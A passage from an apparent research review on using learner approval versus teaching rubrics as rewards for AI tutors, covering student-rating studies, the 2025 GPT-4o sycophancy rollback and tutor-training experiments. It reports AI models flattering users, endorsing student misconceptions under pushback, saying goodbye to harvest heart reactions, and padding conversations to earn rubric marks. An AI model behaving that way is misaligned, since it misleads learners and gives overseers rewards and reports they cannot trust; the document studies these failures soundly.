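The exam results were misleading too. Students whose professors got good results in the first mathematics course went on to do worse in related courses. Professors with more experience and higher rank tended to have students who did worse at first but better later. The physicist Orzel, in *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated*, describes the negative correlation between early and later results as small, but the data cover more than 10,000 students. Performance and learning can therefore differ over the course of a degree. Any reward based on immediate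 success has this problem, even if it ignores approval.

### Ratings of AI feedback

None of these ratings concerned comments on a student's own work. *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared AI feedback with comments that educators had written in advance for a real course. The participants were 197 US college students recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each student took a test, worked through 13 practice questions with feedback on every answer, and took the same test again, all in about an hour. The AI system used GPT-5 to respond to each answer, showed the most relevant lecture slide, and offered a spoken explanation of the slide.

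Students rated the AI feedback as more specific, clearer, more concise and more motivating, and reported less mental effort. Their trust in the feedback and their ratings of its correctness did not differ significantly. Both groups improved on the test, and they did not differ significantly after adjusting for the first test (p = 0.34).

Zhao and colleagues describe the learning as equivalent, but a non-significant difference doesn't establish that, and they report no test of equivalence. Their figures imply a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations, probably in favour of the AI, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.15 to 0.42. The gap in satisfaction, about 0.29, lies inside that interval. The AI feedback could therefore have improved learning as much as it improved satisfaction, or made learning slightly worse. The experiment is too small to show whether ratings and learning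 diverged.

The study also can't show what students were responding to. The AI feedback was tailored to their answers and came with slides and narration, while the educators' comments were fixed, and students knew which kind they were getting. It is unclear whether the lower mental effort was a good sign. Zhao and colleagues point out that students may have wasted less effort on finding the relevant information or thought less deeply about the material.

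The Berkeley programming data, in which students rated an AI tutor's comments on their failed code, show in more detail what students approve of. Niousha and colleagues counted a comment as approved if the student chose either of the two "helpful" options. They fitted three logistic regressions, which estimate how each property of a comment changes the odds of approval when the others stay the same. One used the teaching rubric, another what the student did in the next submission, and the third both. Positive numbers mean more approval, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

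| Property | Rubric only | Next submission only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises that there is a mistake | −0.16 | | −0.52* |
| Locates the mistake | 0.14 | | 0.26 |
| Withholds the answer | −0.20 | | −0.21 |
| Gives relevant guidance | 0.44* | | 0.35* |
| Makes the next step clear | −0.18 | | −0.10 |
| Fits the student's earlier work | −0.19 | | −0.11 |
| Sounds natural | 1.09 | | 1.26 |
| Share of sentences that influenced the edit | | 0.42* | 0.43* |
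| Share of those applied correctly | | 0.19* | 0.18* |
| Came from the older tutor | −0.30* | −0.23* | −0.24* |
| Pseudo-R² | 0.0048 | 0.0047 | 0.0064 |

The models leave out tone, the eighth point on the rubric, because every comment passed it. Suppose a student has a 50% chance of approving a comment that had no influence on their edit. With a coefficient of 0.42, the chance rises to 60% if every sentence in the comment influenced the edit. Relevant guidance has a similar effect. Niousha and colleagues suggest that the negative coefficient for recognising a mistake might mean that students dislike hearing what is wrong without hearing what to do about it. But this coefficient is barely significant, and in only one model.

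The last row is the most informative. Pseudo-R² measures how much better a model fits than one that gives every comment the same chance of approval, and here the improvement is well under 1%. The next submission predicted approval more reliably than the rubric did, but the two sets of predictors fit equally well overall. Students' approval depended mostly on other things, such as their mood, the difficulty of the problem or how much they already knew.

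Students approved more when they applied the advice correctly, but correct application may not mean they had learned from it. They were more likely to apply it correctly when the tutor had given the answer away (79% versus 53% for the newer tutor), which Niousha and colleagues attribute to copying. Withholding the answer had no significant effect on approval, but the tutors revealed answers so rarely that an effect would have been hard to detect.

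Students rated 41% of the newer tutor's comments but only 30% of the older one's, or about 38% overall. This difference could distort the comparison. As an invented example, suppose one tutor helps half the time, and students rate half of its helpful comments and a quarter of its unhelpful ones. Two-thirds of its ratings will be positive. A tutor that helps only 40% of the time would get the same share if students rated half of its helpful comments but only a sixth of its unhelpful ones. Students might instead rate comments more often when they are frustrated, and the ratings alone can't show which pattern holds.

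Requiring everyone to respond avoids that problem but brings others. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (Karjus, Leoste and Õun, 2026) studied an Estonian university course in which students wrote a short reflective essay each week, asked a chatbot for feedback, and commented on whether it was useful. The 283 students produced 2,988 complete sets of essay, feedback and comment. Finding the feedback helpful was not associated with writing a more reflective essay the next time. However, 94% of essays were at the same level of reflection, which left little room for an association to appear. A detector also classified 28% of the essays as probably AI-generated.

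Approval also fell during the semester. The share of students' comments that mainly praised the feedback for usable suggestions dropped from 67% on the first assignment to 43% on the last, even though a revised prompt had made the feedback slightly more specific. Students may have become more discerning, or just tired of the task.

### What ratings can be used for

University students' ratings of their teachers are, on average, almost unrelated to how much the students learn. But results from the 34 studies that controlled for ability varied much more than chance would explain, so the average may combine courses where higher ratings go with more learning and courses where they go with less. The two crossover trials differed in this way. In both, ratings depended strongly on the teaching method, but the higher-rated method produced more learning in only one. No experiment here on AI feedback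 measured learning precisely enough to show whether ratings are related to it.

Developers could not correct learners' ratings for both the Harvard and the Baylor students with a single adjustment, such as adding points to any reply that makes the learner work. The Harvard trial suggests that relative beginners with hard problems underrate teaching that makes them work. Matching their ratings to their test scores would mean adding about 1.0 standard deviations to the active class's ratings, whereas at Baylor it would mean subtracting about 0.3. These figures are rough because ratings and test scores are different quantities.

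The evidence is stronger that ratings measure something else of value. Learners notice some faults that an outside judge might miss. In the Estonian course, complaints that the chatbot had misread the essay or the task reached 19% of responses in one week, and the Berkeley scale had an option for misleading or wrong feedback. Students' sense that they are learning may also matter in itself, since Park and colleagues cite research in which students with mistaken beliefs about their learning were more likely to leave science degrees. Enjoyment can also be the main goal of a class. McCarty, who taught in the Harvard experiment, told The Hechinger Report that he still lectures much more in a course meant to inspire students.

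These experiments barely test whether approval keeps learners working. Students in the Prolific experiment found the AI feedback more motivating but did not spend significantly longer on the practice questions. However, they were paid to finish, so they had less reason to give up than someone studying alone at home.

The tests also came soon after the teaching, within minutes in both crossover trials. Effortful practice often shows more of its benefit after a delay, so the active class at Harvard might have had a larger lead a week later. The ratings would then have been even more misleading. Among these studies, only Carrell and West's followed students into later courses. Its ratings matched students' early results but not their later ones, which suggests that an immediate test can make approval look like a better guide to learning than it is.

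## What happened when user ratings became a reward

In April 2025 OpenAI used approval ratings to train the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Within days it withdrew the new version for sycophancy (telling people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful). Most of what outsiders know about the episode comes from OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

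### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The weights on these signals help determine which replies training reinforces. The update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

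Before launch, OpenAI tested the model offline on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it required for a launch measured sycophancy. It then ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new model and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who chat with each model before its release, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the model based on the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

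The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured user approval, which the model had been trained to win. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four interviewees said that users in the A/B test preferred this version's replies to other candidates' and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the version was too keen to validate people, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

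OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was absurdly flattering. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to let bad behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to try some models first on volunteers. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up data as a reward. A student could also be happy all year with a tutor that does her homework, so long-term satisfaction does not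 show that she is learning.

In July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently. Some developers now publish sycophancy scores. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 includes an automated score for unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition.

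### How much was due to the ratings?

The case doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, because OpenAI released several changes together and has not published a comparison with a model that lacked only the ratings. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and says memory can also make sycophancy worse in some cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report the firmer conclusion that teams inside the company found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

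However, the version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the model annoying in this way. If the reward from ratings was new in April, something else had already made the March version flatter people. It isn't clear how new the ratings were. In its first statement, OpenAI described them as a normal part of teaching its models, but in its second, it described an additional signal added in this update. Both could be true if OpenAI used the ratings differently for earlier models.

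### Adding approval to a rubric

The four messages to the student who answered 14/3 show how an added signal can weaken the main one. Suppose the main reward is the expert rubric score, and a developer adds the approval score multiplied by a weight, w. The hint in message D then scores 0.8 + 0.6w, and the full solution in message C scores 0.7 + 0.8w. D scores higher when w is 0.25 (0.95 to 0.90), but C scores higher when w is 1 (1.5 to 1.4). They tie when w is 0.5, which gives approval a third of the total weight.

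Message A, which only praises the student's talent, has a reward of 0.2 + 0.9w. Its reward is higher than the hint's when w exceeds 2, and higher than the full solution's when w exceeds 5. The next table shows what training would produce at several values of w, using the same starting model as before and the same penalty for drifting from it (β = 0.1).

| Weight on approval (w) | A: praise | B: "wrong" | C: solution | D: hint | Chance of solving a new problem a week later |
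|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 1% | under 1% | 27% | 73% | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | under 1% | under 1% | 38% | 62% | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | under 1% | under 1% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1% | under 1% | 72% | 27% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 5% | under 1% | 91% | 5% | 0.40 |
| 6 | 73% | under 1% | 27% | under 1% | 0.25 |

These results can occur even when every rating is accurate. Students did like the solution more than the hint, and the hint still scores higher on the rubric. The developer has changed only how much each score counts.

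Learning also suffers well before flattery becomes common. At a weight of 1, only about 1% of the model's messages are empty praise, so a test for flattery would probably find nothing wrong. But the model now gives away the answer in most of its messages, and students do noticeably worse a week later. The tests OpenAI promised could easily miss this change, though they might catch a model that calls every essay brilliant.

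The order switches at a low weight because the two messages have similar rubric scores. If the solution scored 0.5 instead of 0.7, approval would need a weight above 1.5 to reverse the order. An added signal therefore has the most influence on choices where the main signal differs little between the options.

### Changing only the weight

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on a reward for user approval. The reward came from a second model that predicted whether a user would respond to a message with a heart emoji, which happens to about one in a thousand messages from Meta's assistant. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had the same weights in all three versions. Han and colleagues then randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts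 for each.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,100 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The extra goodbyes are an example of over-optimisation. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the version trained without hearts. Many of these questions were probably offers of more help, but a tutor that learned the same habit would ask fewer questions like the one in message D.

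The rise in hearts at the lower weight is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The interval should probably be wider, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent even though one person can send many. The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on expert annotators' preferences, so it doesn't show whether users were worse off. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The experiment shows that giving approval more weight can displace other goals, but not how quickly this would happen with comments on homework.

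### Comments on people's work

Models were adjusting their comments to please people before the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. They then repeated each request with an added sentence, such as "I really like the argument" or "I did not write the argument". The researchers used GPT-4 to judge whether the new comment was more positive than the original. The assistants' comments were more positive when users said they liked the work or had written it, and more negative when users said they disliked it.

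Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated the test on GPT-5.4-mini, both with its default behaviour and with an instruction to put accuracy ahead of agreement. The table shows how often the comment became more positive after the user added each sentence, excluding ties. A sentence with no effect would score about 50%.

| Added sentence | Default model | Told to put accuracy first |
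|---|---|---|
| "I really like…" | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote…" | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write…" | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike…" | 2.2% | 7.1% |

The instruction removed much of the effect of a student saying she liked her work, but little of the effect of her saying she disliked it. A student who says she hates her essay would still tend to get a harsher comment than one who says nothing. Since Naveed and Fain leave out ties, the figures show whether comments became more positive or more negative, but not how often they changed. A more positive comment also isn't necessarily worse, because a good teacher might point out the same mistakes more gently to a student who is proud of her work. Neither experiment checked whether the comments still pointed out the same mistakes.

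Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested more directly whether models stop correcting mistakes. They wrote dialogues in which a student states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the student pushes back by using advanced jargon from the wrong context, claiming that their notes support them, or pleading not to be told they are wrong. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each endorsed or substantially blurred the misconception in about 14% of their final replies. GPT-5.2's rate was highest after the plea (18%) and lowest after jargon (8%). Claude's was highest after jargon (18%) and lowest after the plea (9%).

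The same two models also served as judges, and they often disagreed. Claude flagged 634 of the 4,529 replies as sycophantic, while GPT-5.2 flagged only 120, none of them its own. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed the disagreements themselves and nearly always sided with the judge that had flagged the reply. They then checked a sample of 98 replies that both judges had passed and found that 10 were sycophantic. If that rate held for all such replies, the overall rate of sycophancy would be roughly 23% rather than 14%, though the sample is small. These results are a problem for developers who want to replace approval with an LLM judge's rubric scores, because a judge that misses sycophancy will reward it.

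In *Check My Work?* (2025), models' accuracy changed when a simulated student suggested an answer, but the effect was smaller for more capable models. Both studies used artificial dialogues, so neither shows how often real students receive such replies or what they learn from them.

Two experiments tested the effects on people's work. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 students each debugged machine-learning models with a more sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. They relied on both about equally, but followed wrong or irrelevant advice more often with the more sycophantic one, which led them towards worse results. Naveed and Fain had 198 people draft two emails and revise them after comments from one of four versions of the assistant. The final emails were about equally good across the four versions. Compared with the default assistant, the accuracy-first one changed the final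 score by somewhere between −0.13 and 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The emails were simple and people weren't tested later without help, so the study provides little evidence about learning to write.

### Do people rate sycophantic replies higher?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined a personal conflict and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. In all three, people rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the model more. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

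The difference in ratings was modest. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) put it at 0.46 points on a seven-point scale for the live chats. The confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a randomly chosen rating of the sycophantic model would be higher than one of the other model roughly 59% of the time.

Training can greatly amplify a preference of this size, depending on how hard the developer optimises. Suppose a reward model learns that people prefer a sycophantic reply to an honest one 59% of the time. The formula for turning preferences into scores then gives the sycophantic reply a lead of ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36. If the main model starts out equally likely to give either reply, and β is again 0.1, it ends up giving the sycophantic one about 97% of the time. With a penalty ten times stronger (β = 1), it would do so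 only 59% of the time.

Users may not be able to correct for this when they rate. Fortune (2026) reports that Cheng's participants found the two kinds of reply about equally objective. But those replies were about personal conflicts, which have no answer key. A student who can check her algebra may be less impressed by a tutor that agrees with her.

More flattery doesn't always win more approval. In a separate experiment by Naveed and Fain, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of the assistant. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was lower with the accuracy-first version (3.76) than with the default (4.41). The two versions instructed to be sycophantic did no better than the default, perhaps because the default already agreed with people so often. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, and the experiment can't separate the effect of its tone from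 that of its disagreement.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset of human preferences used for training. Agreeing with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose, though people also favoured truthful replies. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement of a misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Sycophantic comments on people's arguments became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but they were present before it began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed too.

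### What a thumbs-down is worth

OpenAI still considers ratings useful, and says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues found some support for this at Meta. Users whose share of thumbs-down ratings on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 7% lower odds of still using the assistant in the second week. The link may not be causal, since people who dislike chatbots may both rate them badly and leave. Still, learners do notice faults, such as feedback that misreads their essay, so ratings may be worth keeping as a minimum standard.

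People also dislike some replies that are right. Meta's model for predicting heart reactions sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely react well to a refusal. A student may react the same way to an accurate correction. Before a developer trains on a thumbs-down, someone has to read the exchange to judge whether the reply was wrong or only unwelcome.

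## Training experiments that reward a teaching rubric

A developer can reward a model for comments that score well on a teaching rubric, instead of asking learners which comments they like. The reviews of feedback research give some idea of what the rubric should include, although nobody ran the underlying studies for this purpose.

### Six criteria from the reviews

The rubric in the next table is based on the reviews' findings, and each criterion is worth one point. Effect sizes come from Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 review unless another source is listed.

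| Criterion | Evidence | How a judge would score it |
|---|---|---|
| Is correct | Most feedback studies assumed accurate feedback, so they barely test this | Compare every statement with a worked solution and with the student's work; one false statement loses the point |
| Locates the error in the work | High-information feedback averaged 0.99 in the 2020 review, against 0.46 for corrective feedback | Write down which line the comment points to, then check that the error is there |
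| Says how to proceed | Meyer and colleagues report that hints, explanations and worked examples do better than a bare verdict | Write down what the student could do next, using only the comment |
| Reports progress since the last attempt | 0.55 with this feature, 0.28 without | Compare the two attempts and check that the comment names a real change |
| Neither praises nor criticises the person | 0.09 with praise, 0.34 without; 0.08 when the threat to self-esteem was high, 0.47 when it was low | Any remark about talent, intelligence or character loses the point |
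| Does not discourage | −0.14 for discouraging feedback, 0.33 for the rest | Any suggestion that the student can't succeed loses the point |

Of these criteria, correctness has the least support in the reviews, but it has to come first for a language model because models sometimes misread a student's work. The evidence for locating the error is indirect, because high-information feedback differs from corrective feedback in several ways.

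Telling students about their progress has some of the best support in the 1996 review, but none of the training experiments below has a criterion for it. A judge would need both the student's previous attempt and the current one to score it, and a chatbot may not have both. The criterion on praise covers only praise of the student as a person, because praise for effort or strategy can help.

For the student who answered 14/3, the hint in message D scores 5. It misses only the point for progress, which no comment on a first attempt can earn. The full solution in message C scores 4 because it doesn't show her where she went wrong. "Wrong" (message B) scores 3, and the praise for her talent (message A) scores 2. These scores rank the messages in the same order as the invented figures for success on a new problem a week later. However, the one-word verdict gets half marks just for containing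 nothing false, personal or discouraging. A better rubric would require every comment to meet those three criteria and award points only for the other three. D would then score 2, C would score 1, B would score 0, and A would fail.

Message C would score as high as D if it opened with one more sentence, "You multiplied the x by 3 but not the 2". The six criteria therefore don't show whether a tutor should explain the solution or ask a question that leads to it.

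### When should giving the solution cost points?

In the 1996 review, feedback that gave the correct solution worked better on average than feedback that didn't, yet most tutoring rubrics penalise a tutor for giving it. *MMTutorBench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), for example, awards a mark for stopping at the student's next step. On 66 mathematics problems, human experts earned that mark 97% of the time, GPT-4o 29%, and ChatGPT's study mode, a setting meant for learners, 11%.

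The conflict arises partly because the solution is compared with different alternatives. Feedback without the solution includes bare verdicts like message B, while under a tutoring rubric the alternative is a good hint like message D. Giving the solution could easily be better than giving a bare verdict but worse than giving a good hint.

How a rubric should score a full solution also depends on the outcome it is meant to improve. The 1996 review mostly measured performance, which a student can improve by copying. So a full solution should score high if the aim is to finish this exercise, and lower if the aim is for the student to solve the next one alone. Whoever writes the rubric has to choose the outcome before deciding whether a solution gains or loses points.

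Timing also matters, because a hint is useless to a student who can't act on it. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalises a tutor for giving the answer prematurely, but allows a direct explanation once the student has made enough attempts, stays stuck, or explicitly asks for one. The annotators for *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2026) also agreed that the solution is the better reply when hints have clearly failed.

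A workable seventh criterion would require the comment to leave the student any step she can still do herself. The judge would need the whole conversation to apply it. The criterion should also be stricter than *PEARL*'s rubric about requests, since a student who would rather not think can ask for an explanation in her first message. If the judge accepts every such request, the reward again depends on what the student wants.

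### PEARL: rewarding a whole conversation

Chang and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, to tutor simulated students in mathematics. It first imitated 193,000 samples of tutoring by another model, DeepSeek-V3.2. They trained a separate language model as the reward model, using 803,000 examples of scores and written reasons from Gemini 3 Pro. During reinforcement learning, the tutor held eight conversations about the same problem with the same simulated student, and training reinforced the ones that scored best. Because the reward model scored complete conversations, a tutor's question could earn credit for something the student worked out several turns later.

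The rubric has eight dimensions, and adding up the raw scores would let the most variable one dominate. Suppose the eight conversations differ by up to 0.8 on giving away the answer but only by 0.1 on accuracy. Training on the sum would mostly teach the tutor to hold back answers. Chang and colleagues instead calculated how many standard deviations each conversation was above or below the group's average on each dimension, then averaged the results across the eight dimensions. They also rounded the scores to five levels so that tiny differences would not count. A conversation that failed to complete the lesson received no reward on any dimension.

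A newer Gemini model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the results out of 100. The table also shows GPT-5.1, which had instructions to teach by asking questions but no special training.

| Dimension | Before training | After training | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7 | 88.6 | 94.1 |
| Not giving the answer too early | 41.1 | 76.5 | 51.6 |
| Completing the lesson | 92.2 | 94.7 | 95.2 |
| Manageable amount of information | 72.3 | 86.9 | 94.2 |
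| Guiding by questions | 73.1 | 77.3 | 85.5 |
| Prompting the student to reflect | 37.0 | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| Adapting to the student | 60.9 | 73.5 | 90.0 |
| Emotional support | 90.7 | 93.3 | 94.6 |
| Average | 69.1 | 84.2 | 85.7 |

Two dimensions, holding back the answer and prompting reflection, account for about two-thirds of the improvement. The scores may also overstate how much the tutor improved, because one Gemini model supplied the data for the reward and a closely related model graded the result. Any bias the two models share would raise both the reward and the grade.

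A better check came from experienced teachers, who compared pairs of complete conversations without knowing which model had produced them. Counting a tie as half a win, they preferred the trained tutor to the original model 66% of the time, so the training improved something that teachers could recognise. They also preferred GPT-5.1 to the trained tutor 57% of the time, even though GPT-5.1 gave away answers much more readily. Perhaps they cared more about accuracy and adapting to the student, where GPT-5.1 was ahead. The rubric's equal weighting of eight dimensions is a guess about what matters, and these teachers may have disagreed with it.

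The experiment also produced over-optimisation. Without a penalty for length, reinforcement learning lengthened the average conversation from about 7 rounds to 17, probably because each extra question was another chance to earn marks. Many real students would have left conversations that long. A small penalty for extra turns brought the average back to 7 rounds. The overall training reward rose slightly, from 92.1 to 92.9, but the score for guiding by questions fell from 93.3 to 88.6.

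### Reward models for correcting mistakes

Petukhova and Kochmar worked on the narrower task of writing a single reply to a student who has made a maths mistake. They started with MRBench, a collection of tutors' replies that people had labelled on eight criteria, and combined the labels into a weighted score. Locating the mistake, giving guidance and being coherent each had a weight of 1. Not revealing the answer had a weight of 0.25, and an encouraging tone 0.05.

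Four annotators with degrees in computer science or language technology then compared pairs of replies. When the two scores were clearly different, the annotators agreed with the ranking 88% of the time, but on closer pairs they often had other priorities. In one dialogue, a student had to work out 6 times 9 + 2 and answered 99. A reply that reminded the student to multiply before adding got the higher weighted score, but the annotators preferred "Great try! What was your first step?", which doesn't locate the error. Their choice is reasonable because adding first would have given 66, so the reminder may address a mistake the student didn't make. A rubric with a point for locating the error can reward a confident guess over a question that would reveal the real problem.

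To teach a reward model such preferences, Petukhova and Kochmar had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite replies to be better or worse in one respect, such as clarity or finding the mistake. The best version of the model matched the annotators' choices on 74% of 414 pairs, where guessing would match about half. With half a billion parameters, it outperformed a general-purpose reward model with eight billion, which scored 64%. The 74% is probably a little optimistic, because Petukhova and Kochmar tried several mixtures of training data, with results between 67% and 74%, and chose the best using the same pairs they tested it on.

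They did not use this reward model to train a tutor. A follow-up paper, *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026), trained one by preference optimisation instead. GPT-5 wrote good replies to wrong solutions, and GPT-4.1 spoiled each reply by adding a factual error, missing the student's mistake, revealing the answer, or making the reply less clear or less relevant. This produced 29,390 pairs. The tutor was an eight-billion-parameter model that was also given the correct solution and told whether the student was right.

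Correctness was the hardest criterion to meet. In GPT-5's grading, only 14% of the original model's replies were free of factual errors. Training it to imitate good replies raised this to 60%, and preference optimisation barely changed it. The tutor often copied a wrong number from the problem or the student's work, so Petukhova and colleagues added 20,000 pairs in which the worse reply contained altered numbers, which raised the figure to 70%. When the student was wrong, which is when feedback matters most, it was still only 57%, compared with 97% for GPT-5's own replies. A small model can apparently learn a tutor's style well before it can reliably interpret a student's work.

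People preferred the final tutor to GPT-5 in 54% of 35 comparisons, often because GPT-5 had revealed the answer. With so few comparisons, the true figure could be anywhere from about 38% to 71%. They preferred the final tutor to the version trained only by imitation in 35% of comparisons. The rest were ties or losses, so it is unclear how much preference optimisation added.

Google had already used human preferences about teaching on a larger scale to train LearnLM, a 2024 version of its Gemini models. Petukhova and colleagues say the training rewarded the model for following teaching instructions that a developer or teacher supplies before the conversation. This is a sensible way to handle when the model should give solutions. A teacher could forbid them for homework and allow them for revision, so the model wouldn't need a single rule for every situation. The drawback is that collecting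 so many human judgements is expensive.

### What happens when the reward leaves something out

A rubric can describe good teaching and still omit something every useful reply needs. In *Edu-QuRating*, Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of educational web pages on qualities such as accuracy, engagement and clear sequencing. They trained a small reward model on its choices, then used the reward model to train Qwen3-4B. The prompts were requests from teachers of early reading for things like classroom activities, so the experiment covered teaching material, not comments on students' work.

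For comparison, they tried a second reward, in which a language model checked whether a reply matched a good example in length, format and adherence to the instructions. Another model then compared each trained version's replies with the original model's on 73 new tasks. The table shows how often that model preferred the trained version.

| Reward | Preferred for teaching quality | Preferred for following instructions |
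|---|---|---|
| Format and instructions | 68% | 65% |
| Educational quality | 78% | 41% |
| Both | 81% | 68% |

Rewarding only educational quality seems to have made the replies better lessons but worse answers to the request. The reward model had learned to rate a text in isolation, so the reward didn't directly depend on what the teacher had asked for. With 73 tasks, a model that was no worse than before could have scored 41% by chance, but the rise to 68% with the second reward is too large to be chance.

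In the first row of the table, a reward for format and instructions, with no criterion for teaching, produced more than half of the final gain in judged teaching quality. Either well-organised replies teach better, or the judge gave credit for neat presentation despite its instructions to ignore format. The judge's criteria also overlapped with those in the reward, so part of the remaining gain may have come from the test's close resemblance to the training.

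The same lesson applies to the six criteria for feedback. Suppose a student asks whether her conclusion follows from her evidence and gets a comment on her spelling instead. If the comment is accurate, specific and kind, it scores well even though it doesn't answer her question. Any rubric used for training needs a criterion for whether the feedback answers the student's request.

In *PERSA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) rewarded feedback for resembling one professor's instead of for meeting written criteria. Their main dataset had 200 programming exercises with the professor's comments. They first trained a model to imitate the comments, then used reinforcement learning with a reward model that favored text like the professor's. The model's score on a measure of style rose from 35% to 82% after imitation and to 96% after reinforcement learning. Its wording also overlapped almost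 completely with the professor's on exercises it hadn't seen, which would be hard to achieve unless the professor's comments were very formulaic.

Twelve instructors preferred the professor-like feedback to an ordinary model's in 84% of cases. In the example Ranjan and colleagues give, the ordinary model suggests "checking input handling and edge cases", while the trained one identifies the faulty line and explains how to fix it. The instructors may have been responding more to that extra detail than to the professor's voice. The method also copies whatever the professor does, so if he tells students they are talented, the model will too.

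### Expert preference is still approval

All these experiments show that training can make a model better fit a description of good teaching, and two show that teachers notice the change. None measured whether anyone learned more. The rewards came from language models, computer scientists and a professor, who all judged how a reply looked, as a student does when pressing a thumbs-up button.

Experts should still be better judges than learners in some ways. They can spot false statements, don't need the answer themselves, and aren't flattered by compliments to the student. But they can't see what the student understood, and they may reward things with no clear benefit. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) analysed 2,444 replies to students' mistakes, which people had labelled for whether they found the error, gave guidance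 and made the next step clear. Replies that pressed students to check their answers or explain their reasoning scored higher, and politer replies scored lower. Both results fit the research on feedback fairly well. Replies with a more varied vocabulary also scored higher, which is harder to justify for a child struggling with fractions. A model trained on such scores might learn to vary its vocabulary even when that doesn't help the student.

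*How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) covers AI comments on more than 20,000 drafts of essays by learners of English. Teachers gave the comments average ratings between 4 and 5, and students gave more likes than dislikes, but there was no significant overlap between the comments teachers rated highly and those students liked. Replacing students' ratings with teachers' would therefore change what a model learns. The study had no tests before and after the feedback, so it can't show whose ratings better reflected learning.

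### How well do LLM judges agree with people?

Teachers can't score hundreds of thousands of training replies, so in practice a language model scores them. The table shows the agreement researchers have measured. Kappa runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement).

| What the judge scored | Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of single replies (Petukhova and Kochmar) | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% to 66% |
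| Pairs of single replies (Petukhova and Kochmar) | Their small reward model | 74% |
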